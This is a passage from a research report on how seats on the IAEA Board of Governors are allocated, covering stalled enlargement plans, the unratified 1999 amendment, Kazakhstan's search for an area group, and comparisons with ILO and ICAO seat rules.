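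Western governments would also have to abandon their 1970s position that politics should not decide a state's place in a technical agency. China, India and other states that benefit from the test would have reason to worry about who might be next. The agency also still has to deal with Russia, because its experts at Zaporizhzhia work in a plant that Russian forces control and can reach it only with Russian co-operation. Eklund's warning about South Africa concerned inspections that might be lost in the future, whereas these experts are already on site.

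## Why has the allocation of seats been so hard to change?

The Board removed South Africa by a simple majority, but no majority of the Board can create a seat or move one between areas. The Statute fixes the number of seats and their distribution, and amending it takes two steps, according to the notes to *22 U.S.C. § 2026*. Two thirds of the members voting at the General Conference must approve the amendment, and two thirds of all members must then accept it under their own constitutional procedures. The amendment then binds every member, including those that never accepted it.

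Developing countries began pressing for more elected seats in the 1950s, and the amendments of 1961 and 1970 gave them some. They renewed the demand in 1977 but have gained none since. The only seat added since then is China's designated one. According to Mayhew, the Board recommended it in 1984 "unanimously and even without any discussion". That seat had one obvious candidate, whereas every plan for more elected seats raised the question of which areas would get them.

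### The African and Asian plan of 1977

Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan proposed three more elected seats for Africa and two more for the Middle East and South Asia, which would have enlarged the Board from 34 members to 39. Their plan would also have let elected members stand for a second consecutive term. According to the sponsors' figures, which the IAEA circulated with the plan, a little over a fifth of the member states in these two areas were on the Board, compared with more than 30 per cent in each of the other areas. Pakistan's governor calculated that states in the two areas waited an average of more than nine years between turns, compared with less than six elsewhere.

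Nigeria's governor explained that the sponsors wanted new seats because "no region would be persuaded to give up a seat". But new seats also reduce the weight of existing ones. Mexico supported the idea, although it pointed out that Latin America's share of the Board would fall from 17 to 15.4 per cent.

The United Kingdom's governor argued that a larger Board would be less efficient. He also found the plan illogical, because asking for more seats implied that many countries in these areas wanted to serve, while allowing re-election implied that they were content to let the same few represent them. The United States argued that technical advancement and financial support should count alongside geography. Niger replied that it would be "absurd" if the areas with the main uranium producers could not make themselves heard.

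The sponsors could not have forced the plan through. At least 73 of the agency's 109 members had to accept any amendment. North America, Western Europe and Eastern Europe had 36 members between them. If all 36 had refused, the plan would have needed acceptance from every other member, including Japan, Australia and South Africa.

In 1978 the sponsors reduced their request to one seat for each area, but still found no consensus. Senegal pointed out that the General Conference had adopted the 1970 amendment by a vote, so it did not need unanimity. Senegal was right, but an amendment that many members opposed would probably have stalled at the second step, ratification by member states. Delegates kept seeking consensus, which gave a few opponents more power than the Statute gives them.

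The Board then repeatedly debated the question and sent its records to the General Conference, which asked it to keep consulting. In 1982 the Board's chairman admitted that no formula could "find general favour" and that opinions sometimes differed even within an area group.

### Spain, Italy and the "blocking third"

Some technically advanced states were also dissatisfied. In 1982 Spain proposed awarding designated seats to the states with the greatest nuclear generating capacity at the end of the previous year, using figures the agency had verified. The number of seats, both designated and elected, would rise automatically with the agency's membership. Spain, which was building reactors and could expect to qualify for designation, expected 20 states to do so in 1983 and 23 by 1987.

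Spain's criterion would have been far easier to apply than "most advanced". But it would have given no credit for enrichment, research or uranium mining, so states strong in those fields had reason to object.

By 1985 Spain had settled on a Board of 44. In August 1986 Italy proposed a different Board of the same size, with Belgium, Spain and Sweden as co-sponsors and Portugal joining later. Italy's plan gave two regions, Africa and the Middle East and South Asia, all five of the elected seats that the 1977 sponsors had wanted. It also raised Western Europe's designated seats from four to seven. Five countries took turns in the fourth of those seats. Under the plan they would have had four seats to share, and all of them except Switzerland sponsored it.

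Belgium was franker, telling the Board in 1985 that Spain's formula kept the "blocking third", without which "no proposal for revision had any chance of success". A blocking third is just over a third of the Board's votes, enough to defeat any decision that needs a two-thirds majority. One such decision is the amount of the budget, most of which Western countries paid.

Belgium presumably had the Western countries and their allies in mind. The last column of this table shows the number of seats held by North America, Western Europe, Japan and Australia, assuming Japan and Australia kept their designated seats.

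| Board or plan | Designated | Elected | Total | Votes that block a two-thirds decision | Seats held by the Western group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board in 1977 | 12 | 22 | 34 | 12 | 12 |
| African and Asian plan, 1977 | 12 | 27 | 39 | 14 | 12 |
| Spain, 1985 | 20 | 24 | 44 | 15 | 15 |
| Italy, 1986 | 17 | 27 | 44 | 15 | 15 |
| Chair's package, 1997 | 17 | 24 | 41 | 14 | 12 or 13 |

The Western group had exactly enough votes to block a decision in 1977. The African and Asian plan would have left it two votes short, while the Spanish and Italian plans would have left it with exactly enough. The group's twelve members in June 1977 probably did vote together, joining South Africa to make up the thirteen votes against giving South Africa's seat to Egypt.

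Keeping the blocking third did not persuade the United States, which warned that a Board of 44 would find it harder to reach consensus and might turn from an executive body into a legislative one. The Soviet Union saw "no sufficient justification" for Spain's plan. Argentina suggested a Board of 38, with six areas instead of eight, but that plan did not advance either.

The only concrete result of eleven years of consultations was a 1988 decision to open two of the Board's committees, on technical assistance and on the budget, to states outside the Board. The Board could do that without amending the Statute.

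By 1994 Argentina had turned against any enlargement. It told the IAEA that the Board reflected a "delicate balance" and was already about as large as it could be without losing efficiency. Argentina was almost always on the Board, thanks to its arrangement with Brazil, so it had little to gain from a larger one. Algeria wanted at least a third of the agency's members to have seats. A quarter had them at the time, and the proportion has since fallen below a fifth.

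### The Chair's package of 1997

In April 1997 the Board's chairman, Peter Walker, tried to settle three disputes together: the size of the Board, the criteria for designation, and which area each state belonged to. His memorandum, which the IAEA sent to the General Conference, proposed a Board of 41.

Walker's plan would have abolished the category of globally advanced states and given each area a fixed number of designated seats. Latin America, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and South Asia, and the Far East would each have gained one. He probably had particular countries in mind. Argentina and Brazil could have stopped swapping seats, and Ukraine and South Korea, which other delegations had already proposed for designation, would have been obvious candidates for the new seats.

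The Western group would have lost its own blocking third under this plan. That may have mattered less after the Cold War, when several Eastern European governments were moving closer to the West.

Walker also attached a list that assigned every member to an area by geography, "purely for electoral purposes". It placed Israel in the Middle East and South Asia. He insisted that no part of the package could take effect without the rest, so that states would accept the parts they disliked for the sake of those they wanted. But a state opposed to one part then had to oppose all three.

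Africa had more members than any other area on Walker's list, but it would have received no new designated seat and only one and a third more elected seats, counting shares of floating seats. The African Group submitted its own amendment that June, and Morocco had a separate one. The General Conference welcomed all three proposals that autumn but did not endorse any.

### The 1999 amendment

Japan proposed the text that the General Conference finally approved on 1 October 1999, with Slovenia's changes to the rules on assigning states to areas. It would expand the Board from 35 to 43 seats, raising the number of designated seats from 13 to 18 and elected seats from 22 to 25. Most of the new seats would therefore be designated, although the sponsors of the 1977 plan had asked only for elected seats. The designated share would rise from 37 to 42 per cent.

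The amendment cannot take effect until the Board adopts a list placing every member of the agency in an area and the General Conference confirms that list. Laura Rockwood of the VCDNP explained to delegates in 2025 that each body must approve the list by 90 per cent of those present and voting. The text had required only two thirds before Slovenia's change. Any later revision of the list would also need consensus within every area it affected.

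These conditions met the concerns of the Arab states. In July 1998 Kuwait had written on their behalf that they could accept any solution that did not put Israel in the Middle East and South Asia area before a comprehensive peace. The 90 per cent rule gives them a veto, because four members can defeat the list if all 35 Board members vote. In 2025–26 the Board had four Arab members: Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia.

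The compromise made the amendment easier to adopt but much harder to bring into force. Some of the governments Mayhew asked said that even a draft list would be too politically sensitive, while others said that several drafts existed.

### Seventy acceptances out of 122

The other condition is acceptance by two thirds of the members, and the number required keeps rising as states join the agency. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) lists the 68 acceptances up to June 2025 with their dates, so readers can also calculate the total for earlier years. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* adds Niger in December 2025 and Senegal in April 2026.

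| Date | Accepted | Needed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | 47 | 96 | 49 |
| June 2021 | 62 | 116 | 54 |
| June 2025 | 68 | 120 | 52 |
| September 2026 | 70 | 122 | 52 |

The 2026 figure assumes that no other state accepted the amendment over the summer. Between 2007 and 2026, the amendment gained 23 acceptances, but the number it needed rose by 26, so it is now further from taking effect. The amendments of 1961 and 1970 each took effect within three years.

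The states that already have seats gain nothing by sharing them, yet a much higher proportion of them have accepted the amendment than of the members as a whole. Eight of the 13 states designated for 2025–26 have accepted it, and the United States, Russia, China, India and Australia have not. Of the five countries that sponsored the 1977 plan, only Libya and Pakistan have accepted the amendment, leaving Bangladesh, Egypt and Nigeria yet to do so.

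Neglect probably explains more of the delay than opposition does. A government that wants the amendment has to take it through its own constitutional process to gain a share in three more elected seats. It will get that share anyway if enough other states accept the amendment, and it may get nothing if the Board never agrees on the list.

Rivalry over seats cannot be the whole reason that the amendment on seats is still waiting to take effect, because a second amendment from 1999 has also waited for a quarter of a century. That amendment would let the agency adopt its budget every two years instead of annually. No state's place on the Board depends on it, yet the IAEA (2025) still had it among the documents for that year's General Conference. Not every missing acceptance is an oversight, however, since Australia has accepted the budget amendment but not the one on seats, according to the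 Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article XIV, paragraph A, of the Statute*.

### Kazakhstan's search for an area

The Statute is written as if every member belongs to an area, but it does not assign members to areas or require an area group to admit anyone. States that joined the agency after the Soviet Union broke up, along with many Pacific islands, could not find a group that would take them. In 2023 Kazakhstan circulated a list of 17 such "arealess" states, which The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Advocates for Sovereign Equality of IAEA Member States* (2023) calls the first official list of them.

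Kazakhstan had a strong claim to a voice in the agency. More than a thousand Soviet nuclear warheads remained on its territory when it became independent in 1991. Moscow controlled their use, but Kazakhstan agreed to give them up and joined the NPT. It also closed the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, and it mines more uranium than any other country.

None of this got Kazakhstan into an area group. In 2021 it complained that it had been trying for thirty years. It wanted to join the Far East group, but Walker's list had put it in the Middle East and South Asia, and a later proposal by sympathetic states put it in Eastern Europe.

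China, Japan, Mongolia and Vietnam supported Kazakhstan's application in writing, according to the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Kazakhstan* (2025). South Korea attached the condition that Kazakhstan's admission must not affect South Korea's "status in the IAEA Board of Governors". Kazakhstan complained that South Korea then failed to follow through, even though Kazakhstan had backed a South Korean to preside over the 2024 General Conference.

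South Korea stood to lose time on the Board if Kazakhstan joined the Far East group. The group has one elected seat of its own and a share in a floating one. China and Japan hold designated seats, so the other five members competed for the elected seat. If they took strict turns, each would serve two years in every ten. Adding Kazakhstan would reduce that to two years in every twelve.

Appeals to principle achieved little. In 2023 the General Conference voted 99 to 2, with 16 abstentions, for a Kazakh resolution that encouraged area groups to show "appropriate flexibility". In November 2024 the states supporting the arealess members proposed penalizing any group that had left an application unanswered. The group would give up one nomination for an elected seat, which an arealess state could then take. The area groups did not adopt the idea.

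Just before the 2025 General Conference, Kazakhstan finally forced the Far East group to address its membership by announcing that it would run for the group's elected seat against the Philippines, whose turn it was. Delegates negotiated a deal on the floor of the hall, under which the group would admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan unless a member objected before the Board met in November. The Philippines took the seat. Kazakhstan reportedly asked for its admission to be decided separately, possibly so that any member that blocked it would have to do so openly.

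Kazakhstan's admission to the group became official on 21 November 2025, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Achieves a Significant Diplomatic Breakthrough in the IAEA* (2025). Its ministers had continued to cite the country's record. Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Reaffirms Commitment to Peaceful Nuclear Energy at IAEA Conference* reports that, at the 2025 General Conference, the head of Kazakhstan's atomic energy agency recalled that the country had closed its nuclear test site and renounced its arsenal. But Kazakhstan had been able to say the same for three decades, and the group acted only when Kazakhstan challenged the Philippines for a seat.

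Bahrain, Brunei, Cambodia and Nepal have also joined area groups since 2023, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *IAEA Board of Governors Supports Kazakhstan’s Efforts*. Kyrgyzstan is not among the states it names. That leaves twelve of the original 17 without a group: six Pacific island states, four in Central Asia, Laos and Israel. Only three of the twelve (Israel, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan) have accepted the 1999 amendment, although the amendment's list would assign all twelve to an area.

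### Israel's place

Israel's case is harder because its neighbours object to Israel itself, not just to sharing seats with another state. Israel lies in the Middle East and South Asia area, but the Arab members and Iran will not accept it there. States that support the members without an area have suggested placing Israel in Western Europe instead, but it still has no area.

In 1996 the President of the General Conference read out an agreed statement that every member should belong to an area. Iran and Pakistan objected that it was in effect an Israeli draft resolution from the year before. Morocco defended the statement but compared Israel with South Africa, which the African Group had excluded under apartheid and welcomed back afterwards. Morocco's ambassador called this "a fine example" for Israel to follow in its relations with its neighbours.

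On that view, an area group may use admission to put pressure on a government. But the 1999 amendment requires every member to belong to an area group, so the dispute over one state also delays the eight new seats and keeps the eleven other states that have no group waiting.

### Iran's complaint

Since 2015 Iran has criticised the Board's structure more broadly, objecting to the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of technologically advanced states. It argues that this membership places the more representative General Conference below a body on which most member states can never sit. The United Kingdom replied that the Board was the agency's highest policy-making body. The United States defended the 1999 amendment as the proper way to change the Board's composition, although it has not accepted the amendment.

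Iran has an interest in weakening a Board that was investigating its nuclear programme and has since reported it to the Security Council. But its description of the Board as "self-perpetuating" is partly accurate. Designated members help to choose the next year's designated members, and the same states return almost every time. The term goes too far, though, because elected members have outnumbered designated ones since 1973 and used their majority against South Africa. Most IAEA members can also sit on the Board eventually, even if they have to wait many years.

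Iran hasn't accepted the 1999 amendment either, which is consistent with its objection to designated seats, since the amendment would add five of them. But most arealess states want the existing amendment to take effect, and fear that reopening the whole article would mean waiting another decade or more. Critics of the present Board therefore disagree about what should replace it, which helps to keep it in place.

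Wider divisions among members make agreement on a list even less likely. In September 2026 the General Conference adopted none of its five customary resolutions, according to Russia's mission in Vienna, as reported in RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026) ("The IAEA General Conference adopted none of its five resolutions this year").

### Fixing a formula at the founding

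Since 1977, only the addition of China's seat has required amending the Statute. Governments made the other changes without an amendment. Western European states agreed to take turns, the Board opened two committees to other members, and the Far East group admitted Kazakhstan.

Founders can leave some numbers out of a treaty, or write in a rule that adjusts them. Spain's original plan would have made the Board grow with the agency's membership, without a negotiation over each enlargement. The drawback is that the Board could become large, since one with seats for a third of today's members would have about 60. A Board of fixed size could instead recalculate each area's share every few years, but some areas would then lose seats automatically, and governments that expected such losses might refuse to sign the treaty. The IAEA's founders offered secure seats partly to bring in the states whose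 materials and expertise they needed.

A promise to review the seat formula later would do little by itself, because the Board has been reviewing Article VI for most of its history. The rule for what happens when talks fail matters more. Under the current rule, the existing allocation stays in force, so the states it favours lose nothing. If the formula expired on a set date, those states would need a new agreement as much as everyone else, but the agency might have no lawful board if the talks broke down.

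This is a particular problem for any plan to start an AI agency with seats for the most capable states and add seats for restraint later. By then the capable states would hold the seats, and the change would probably need their consent. Bargaining over restraint would be easier before they joined.

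## Do states value the seat as a mark of rank, or for the influence it brings?

It matters whether governments campaign for a designated seat because they want the title or the vote. A board can grant titles with little downside, but each vote it gives to one state reduces the weight of the others.

States that mainly want rank should prefer a designated seat to an elected one with the same vote, publicize it at home, and resent it when other states get one. If states mainly want influence, they should care about being on the Board when it makes decisions, and not about whether they were designated or elected.

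But designation also keeps a state on the Board longer, so a government that cared only about influence would still prefer it. The most useful evidence comes from cases where a state could have only the title or only the longer stay.

### How governments announce a seat

Two states elected in September 2023 said how they would use their votes. President Volodymyr Zelensky promised to strengthen nuclear safety and called for an end to Russia's "nuclear blackmail", according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine elected to IAEA Board of Governors*. South Korea's government pledged to play an active role on North Korea's nuclear programme and on contaminated water from Japan's Fukushima plant, as Asia Business Daily's *Korea Joins IAEA Board as 19th Member* reports. Both countries have a neighbour whose conduct the Board discusses, so they had obvious uses for a vote.

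Romania made more of the honour when it won an elected seat in 2025. Its foreign ministry said the election recognised six decades of nuclear expertise, and mentioned the Cernavodă power plant and the country's research institutes (Marica (2025), in *Romania elected to IAEA Board of Governors for first time since 2010*). But Romania had already served nine terms, and area groups generally decide whose turn it is, so the election was weak evidence of what other states thought of its nuclear expertise. Greece, which has no nuclear power plants, said in 2026 that its election confirmed its contribution to the agency's work and its commitment to multilateral diplomacy, according to Reporter.gr. Governments can evidently present an elected seat as recognition too, and they choose what it is recognition for.

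Two official sources, one South African and one Spanish, mentioned their country's seat without saying that the Board ranks the country among the most advanced in nuclear technology, although designated states could tell their citizens this. When South Africa took the Board's chair in 2016, SAnews, the government's news service, called the country one of the Board's "permanent members". In 2021 the Permanent Representation of Spain in Vienna mentioned Spain's designation as another reason for the country to support the agency.

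Calling a state a "permanent member" also claims rank, since most readers will know the phrase from the UN Security Council. But a government that uses it is expressing pride in how long the state stays on the Board, not in its technology. If governments are proud of permanence itself, it will be hard to tell whether they value the seat for rank or for influence. Six announcements are also a small sample, and governments write press releases to make any appointment sound like an achievement.

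### South Korea's campaign

고, 이 and 이 (2000) write in *IAEA 헌장 제6조 개정 및 향후 전망 분석* ("Analysis of the Revision of Article VI of the IAEA Statute and Its Prospects") that South Korea had wanted a regular designated seat for some twenty years. The three worked at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, which had produced studies in 1991 and 1992 on how the country could get one.

They gave two main reasons for wanting the seat. A standing member can always take part in the agency's major decisions. It also receives what amounts to official international recognition as an advanced nuclear state. They thought this recognition was important for South Korea, which ranked about seventh in the world in nuclear power, and expected it to help the country sell nuclear technology abroad.

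This is better evidence of a desire for rank than a press release, because the paper was written for South Korean nuclear specialists and listed recognition separately from influence. The paper is not a neutral source, since it came from an institute that develops the technology South Korea hoped to export. The export argument also treats rank as a means to something else, since a government that doesn't care about prestige for its own sake might still want the seat as a credential to show customers. But South Korea had no designated seat when it won a contract in 2009 to build four reactors in the United Arab Emirates.

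South Korea has often held an ordinary seat on the Board. It was elected for the nineteenth time in 2023, and nineteen two-year terms cover as many as 38 of the 68 years from 1957 to 2025. Designation would have filled the gaps between terms, which matter to South Korea because the Board may take up North Korea's weapons programme in a year when Seoul has no vote.

South Korea seems to want both rank and influence, and its officials have had little reason to say which they value more. The 1999 amendment would give the Far East a third designated seat, which 고 and colleagues expected to go to South Korea. Mayhew records that six years after the amendment was adopted, South Korea complained that states "should not conduct themselves indefinitely as though there were no agreement". When the country first chaired the Board, in 2021, a foreign ministry official described the chairmanship as "an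 international recognition" of its work on non-proliferation and peaceful nuclear power, according to Daum's *Korea to chair IAEA for first time*. When a South Korean became president of the General Conference in 2024, the foreign ministry called the country a "top-five major nuclear energy country" and said in the same sentence that it had a significant security interest in the agency's work.

### Spain's campaign

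Spain's 1985 plan and the Italian plan it co-sponsored a year later both sought three more designated seats for Western Europe, but no more elected ones. Extra elected seats would also have given Spain more time on the Board. Its choice fits the view that states value the seat as a mark of rank, but it also fits wanting to stay on the Board without leaving after two years.

The sponsors of the Italian plan gave their reasons in a joint paper, reproduced in the IAEA's *Revision of Article VI of the Statute as a Whole* (1987). They argued that Board decisions on safety, waste and safeguards greatly affected Western Europe because it relied heavily on nuclear power. They also wanted medium-sized states without nuclear weapons, which had advanced civil programmes and paid a large share of the agency's costs, to have "timely and continuous involvement" in decisions. Only one of the eight advantages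 they listed was about recognising technical progress, and it concerned Eastern Europe and Latin America, where none of the sponsors were.

The paper also disputed the view that the Board was merely an executive committee. It listed the Board's powers, from appointing the Director General to reporting safeguards breaches to the Security Council, and concluded that the Board took all the important decisions. States that wanted only a title would not have needed to show this. But the paper was meant to persuade rival governments, so a government that wanted prestige would have been unlikely to say so there.

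In June 1987, Spain's governor told the Board that states that had made progress in nuclear energy "now wanted to assume some responsibility and play a greater role in international life", and that it might be dangerous to ignore this wish. Italy had warned the year before of "serious discontent" among states whose co-operation the agency needed. A "greater role" could mean more influence or higher rank, but Italy's warning suggests that these governments felt slighted as well as outvoted.

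Spain never got a seat of its own. By 2000, according to 고 and colleagues, Finland had joined the five states that took turns in the fourth Western European seat. If the six rotated strictly, each would be "most advanced" one year in six. This is a poor way to acquire rank, because everyone involved knows that the title goes to the next state in the queue, but it is a reasonable way to get an extra year on the Board between elected terms. The arrangement's survival is easier to explain if the participants mainly want the extra year.

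### The cost of serving

In 1977, when African and Asian states asked for more elected seats, the United Kingdom doubted that members would want the added burden. Governors do have to prepare for several meetings a year on subjects from reactor safety to the budget, and a small embassy in Vienna may have only a few diplomats to cover all the UN bodies there.

States have thought a temporary seat worth working for, although it would not give them the title "most advanced". The African and Asian states pressed their request for years, Ghana and Tunisia agreed in 1962 to take part without a vote, and Kazakhstan spent three decades trying to become eligible. Ukraine applied seven months before its election in 2023. The title therefore cannot be the only attraction, and these states did not have to be persuaded to stand, as the British view implied they would. The British doubt may still hold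 for some of the smallest members, which can stay away without announcing it.

### What other governments pay for a vote

The best measurements of what a seat is worth come from the UN Security Council. Ten of its fifteen members serve two-year terms and cannot stand again immediately, so researchers can compare the same country on and off the council. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) used this comparison and found that a country's aid from the United States rose by 59 per cent while it was on the council, and its aid from the UN by 8 per cent. For a typical developing country, this came to about $16 million a year from the United States and $1 million from the UN.

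The timing suggests that the donors were paying for votes. The increase in aid was larger in years when the council dealt with major events, reaching about $45 million from the United States, and it disappeared almost as soon as the country's term ended. Prestige should fade more slowly, and donors have no reason to pay more for a recipient's prestige in an eventful year.

*Politics and IMF Conditionality* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2015) examined up to 314 International Monetary Fund (IMF) loan arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008 and found a similar advantage. Countries on the Security Council received about 30 per cent fewer conditions with their loans. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland argue that the IMF's main shareholders wanted influence over the council and offered easier terms to get it.

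Both studies measure what others give to states that already have seats, not what states would give up to get one. Rich countries also compete for seats on the council. Australia spent roughly 25 million Australian dollars on its campaign for the 2013–14 term, and it could not have been hoping for aid or an IMF loan. It may have wanted a say in decisions or recognition as an important country, but the amount it spent does not show how much weight it gave to each.

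Unlike the UN Security Council, the IAEA Board cannot impose sanctions or authorise force, so an aid donor probably values a vote there less, except perhaps before a close decision on a country such as Iran.

Research on status usually looks at how states treat one another. *Recognizing International Status* (Duque 2018) treats an embassy as a sign that the sending government recognises the host state's importance. It finds that states that already host many embassies tend to attract more. If status builds on itself in this way, a Board seat probably adds little to the already secure standing of the United States or China. It could add more for a state like South Korea in the 1990s, whose industry had grown faster than its reputation.

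### Why each new holder lowers the rank of the rest

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on other people not having them. Rank is a positional good. If the Board officially names five states as the most advanced in the world and then adds four more, the first five lose some of their distinction, even though their nuclear technology is as good as before.

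The table shows how many states have held the title. It excludes the three 1957 seats for other uranium producers and a supplier of technical assistance. Egypt gave the Board the membership figures for 1957 and 1973.

| Year | Agency members | Most advanced in the world | Most advanced in their area | Total | Share of members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 60 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17% |
| 1973 | 103 | 9 | 3 | 12 | 12% |
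| 2026 | 182 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 7% |
| If the 1999 amendment took effect | 182 | No separate class | No separate class | 18 | 10% |

Canada shared the top class with four other states in 1957 and presumably shares it with nine today, so its rank is less exclusive. But the agency's membership has grown faster than the list of designated states, so a designated state now ranks above a larger share of the members. Which change matters more to a government depends on which states it compares itself with. Many of the newer members have no nuclear industry, and ranking above them can't mean much to Canada.

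Enlarging the Board also dilutes each member's vote, from 4.3 per cent of the total in 1957, when the Board had 23 members, to 2.9 per cent now that it has 35. Any new member has this effect, but only a new designated member makes the title less exclusive. Designated states that cared mainly about rank should therefore have resisted new designated seats more than new elected ones.

States with designated seats have mostly supported adding more of them, while some have resisted adding elected seats. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada opposed or doubted the elected seats that Africa and Asia wanted after 1977. When China needed a designated seat in 1984, at least eight states that already had one sponsored the amendment to provide it, including Canada, India, Japan and the Soviet Union, according to the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI.A.1 of the Statute* (1984). Most of the current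 designated states have also accepted the 1999 amendment, which would add more designated seats.

China is an unusual case because a list of advanced nuclear states without it would have looked foolish. Governments also had strategic reasons to care who got the other seats. In 1987 the United States raised six concerns about a Board of 44 members, and none was about the worth of a designated seat. That concern might have been embarrassing to mention, but the designated states did not act as though they had it in 1984 either.

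The leading states have not protected the distinction between the two classes of designated seat, so outsiders have to guess which states are in the top class. 고 and colleagues put Australia among the world's top ten and India among the regional picks, but the case for the opposite is at least as good. A government that valued its place in the top class would presumably want others to know about it.

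### Separating the title from the stay

The 1970 dispute over West Germany and Italy fits the rank explanation better. Czechoslovakia complained that the Italian plan gave "undue weight to Western Europe in the permanent seats". The Soviet allies offered a compromise with extra elected seats, which would have let the two countries vote without giving them permanent seats, but supporters of the Italian plan did not accept it.

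Even a government that wanted only influence had good reason to refuse repeated election as a substitute for designation. West Germany and Italy would have had to keep winning elections in a General Conference where the Soviet Union and its allies could campaign against them, so a designated seat was safer. If repeated election had been as good as designation, as Poland claimed, the two would have differed only in title.

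The swap between Argentina and Brazil is a cleaner comparison because the title alternates between them while their votes and length of stay remain the same. The two stopped fighting over the designation once they had an arrangement that kept both on the Board, which suggests that they had mainly wanted secure seats. But the swap also gives them equal shares of the title, so neither has to accept a lower rank than its neighbour.

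A researcher could use the swap to test the value of the title. If designation brings status, other governments should treat Argentina better in its designated years than in its elected ones, for example by sending more senior visitors or supporting more of its candidates for international posts. If only the vote matters, they should treat Argentina the same in both.

For now, the desire for lasting influence explains more of what governments have done than the desire for rank. It accounts for the competition for elected seats, the Western European rotation and the designated states' willingness to expand their group. Rank was a motive for South Korea and probably for Spain, both of which had advanced industries but no regular place among the designated states. Neither country was offered the title without the vote, so nobody knows how much either would have valued the title alone.

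## How do other international bodies reserve seats?

Several other international bodies reserve seats for particular kinds of states, but they differ from the IAEA in what earns a seat, who decides whether a state qualifies, and how easily a state can lose its seat. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) reserve seats for capable states, as the IAEA does. The UN Peacebuilding Commission reserves them for contributors, as the IAEA's founders originally intended to do. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund gives half its seats to developing countries that have accepted limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

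### The ILO and India's claim

The ILO, which sets labour standards, reserved seats for advanced states nearly forty years before the IAEA did. The Treaty of Versailles gave eight of the twelve government seats on the ILO's Governing Body to the members "of the chief industrial importance". The Council of the League of Nations would settle any dispute about which states qualified, under the treaty's labour chapter (reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Chapter I.—Organisation*).

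According to Gidney's *The Development Dichotomy*, Britain had wanted the seats to go to the five main victors of the First World War. Belgium's negotiator objected that winning a war did not qualify a state to regulate labour. The drafters chose industrial importance as a neutral test and left a committee of experts to define it.

The committee settled on seven measures. Four were totals: industrial workers, horsepower used in industry, length of railways and size of the merchant fleet. The other three were workers relative to population, horsepower relative to population, and length of railways relative to land area. The leading state on each measure scored 100 and the others scored in proportion. All the totals except railway length counted double.

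India, then under British rule, had a very large economy but very little industry per head, while Switzerland had a small economy but a lot of industry per head. Their scores, in the figures Gidney reproduces, show how much depended on the choice of measures.

| Measures | India | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial workers, horsepower and merchant fleet, counted double | 146.4 | 29.2 |
| Length of railways | 92.3 | 7.9 |
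| Three measures relative to population or land area | 13.75 | 176.4 |
| Total | 252.45 | 213.5 |

India would have come fourth in this ranking, behind Britain, Germany and France, if only the totals had counted, and near the bottom if only the relative measures had counted.

Switzerland got a seat in 1919 but India did not. The committee had not collected enough statistics in time, and its British member later admitted it had picked states "popularly supposed to be of chief industrial importance". The committee chose Switzerland for its long record of promoting labour regulation. American opposition to more votes for the British Empire also counted against India. When the United States stayed out of the ILO, the Governing Body gave the American seat to Denmark, which scored 119.

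India complained for three years and threatened to reduce its financial contribution. Edwin Montagu, the British minister responsible for India, argued that the committee should count the workers whom ILO rules would affect, though he wanted India to keep its exemptions from some of those rules. Other states also preferred measures that suited them. Poland, which had little access to the sea, wanted to drop the merchant fleet as a measure.

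The ranking also depended on how the committee combined the measures. India came eighth when the committee added the scores, but eleventh when it ranked the states on each measure and added the ranks. India's delegates mocked the relative measures by describing a hypothetical state with two inhabitants, one of them an industrial worker, that would rank fourth in the world.

In September 1922 the League Council gave India and Canada two of the ILO's eight reserved seats, replacing Switzerland and Denmark. Switzerland had argued that its history in labour legislation should decide who got a seat. The French representative conceded that the "man in the street" would consider India a greater industrial state than Sweden. Britain, a member of the Council, supported India. The decision gave the British Empire three of the eight seats, as the Otago Daily Times' *League of Nations* (1922) pointed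 out. An ILO commission then proposed cutting the reserved seats to six, which would have removed India and Canada, but the ILO's conference voted 62 to 8 to keep all eight.

The *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919), as amended, reserves ten of the 28 government seats on the ILO's Governing Body for the members "of chief industrial importance". The Governing Body decides which states qualify after an impartial committee has considered the question. A state that disagrees can appeal to the conference of all members, but the decision stands in the meantime. According to Gidney, the measure since 1983 has been nominal gross domestic product. Although this doesn't measure how a state treats its workers, the procedure is much clearer than the IAEA's, which has no agreed measure, no independent committee and no appeal.

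A state can therefore lose one of the ten seats only if its economy falls behind those of other states. Russia kept its seat when a new Governing Body took office in 2024, two years after launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026) lists Russia's aggression and the process for choosing the ten states as separate items of that year's business.

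The ten states also have unusual power over attempts to abolish their reserved seats. A 1986 amendment would end these seats, but it needs ratification by 125 members, including five of the ten, so any six of them can block it by not ratifying. When Ireland decided to ratify, 116 states had already done so, but only India and Italy were from the ten, according to Irish Legal News' *Ireland backs reform of International Labour Organisation's governing body*. Forty years after the ILO adopted the amendment, the Governing Body is still receiving updates on its ratification. The IAEA's designated states have no special role in amending its Statute.

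### Aviation: a capability seat that needs votes

ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, has three categories of seats on its Council. Article 50 of its founding convention requires "adequate representation" for states of chief importance in air transport, for other states that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and for states whose inclusion ensures that every major region is represented. The convention does not define importance or set the number of seats in each category.

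The Assembly of all members makes both decisions. According to the ICAO's *Supporting Documentation for the Election of Four Additional Member States* (2026), the Assembly holds an election every three years in three parts, one for each category. A state chooses which part to stand in, and if it loses, it can stand again in a later part. Voting is by secret ballot, and a winner needs a majority of the votes cast, so even an unopposed candidate can lose.

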